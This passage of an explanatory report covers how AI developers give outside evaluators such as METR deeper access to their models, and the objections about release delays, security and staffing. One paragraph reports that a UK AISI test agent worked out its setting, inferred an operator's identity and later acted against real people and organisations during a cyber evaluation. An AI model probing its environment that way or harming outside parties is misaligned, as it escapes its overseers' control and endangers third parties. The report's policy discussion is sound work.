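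**Embedded evaluators** work inside the company instead of waiting to be given a model. Dario Amodei proposed them on 12 September 2026, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access like an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff got company hardware, office space and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish without approval, except that Anthropic may remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of model design. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR may tell the public what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether it agrees with the removal.

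METR is the only evaluator on the highest of Anthropic's three access levels, where it can look into incidents and safety practices. SecureBio, a non-profit, works on biosecurity, a classic misuse subject. It is on the lowest level, where evaluators do narrow reviews and need permission to publish. There is a decent reason for SecureBio's limits, since detailed biology results are dangerous to release. But the arrangement suggests that deeper access changes what evaluators study more than longer access does. A tester given a finished model for a month could run more tests, but still could not see the training decisions or internal incidents that METR can now investigate.

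Anthropic had earlier named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, which tried out jailbreaks for UK AISI in 2023 and is now part of Accenture, leads the work. Anthropic pays for it and already had a joint business group with Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet.

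OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, about two months after Altman's promise. They include METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners but argued that the arrangement falls short of employee-level access. He thought it plausibly met OpenAI's weaker commitment under the White House accord, but worried that the company was retreating from its stronger one.

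Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026. Anthropic says the companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Tom's Guide adds that the accord is voluntary and that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they examine and what the public learns. The accord may still matter for companies that had made no such promise before, but it commits Anthropic and OpenAI to less than their leaders had offered two weeks earlier.

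### Delay, security and staff

The most obvious objection developers have to longer access is that it delays releases. Charnock and colleagues accept that it may, and that a model can change so much during 20 business days that testers end up with a different version from the public's. They suggest that a developer who can't spare the time could partly make up for it with deeper access, for instance to log-probabilities, which show how likely the model is to produce each possible next token. If a model gives a dangerous one-word answer to a question 10% of the time, a tester who can only ask the question 100 times will get an estimate with a standard error of 3 percentage points. A tester who can see the probabilities can get the exact figure from a single query. This saves a lot of time on short questions but helps much less with a hacking task that takes hundreds of steps, and Charnock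 and colleagues warn that one kind of access can't generally replace another.

Security is a more serious objection. A tester who can retrain a model or study its filters learns things that would help an attacker, and a tester who works for several developers might carry one company's secrets to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with ordinary measures, such as temporary accounts, activity logs, and interfaces that let testers examine a model without having a copy.

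Those measures protect the developer from the tester, but UK AISI's experience suggests that the outside world also needs protection from the tests. In April 2026 the institute reported that an agent in its closed test environment had worked out which organisation it was in, inferred an operator's identity and pieced together some of the institute's research. Later that year its agents acted against real people and organisations during a cyber evaluation. On 1 October the institute described how it had tightened the environment and what it still had to do. Longer access to stronger models would allow more time for such incidents, so the case for it depends partly on the testers' security.

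There are also few testers. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the METR team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents, and notes that large banks, which Anthropic itself uses as a comparison, get whole teams of resident examiners. Krell has no inside knowledge of the deal, but a simple calculation supports his concern. Six people working full time for 20 business days put in 960 hours. UK AISI spent "thousands of hours" building its suites, so a month of embedded access would not be enough to build comparable tests from scratch, even if the team read no documents.

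Over a year, the same six people would have roughly 10,000 hours, enough to build new tests if they know what they want to measure and the access lasts. METR also starts with an advantage because it had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, argued in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.
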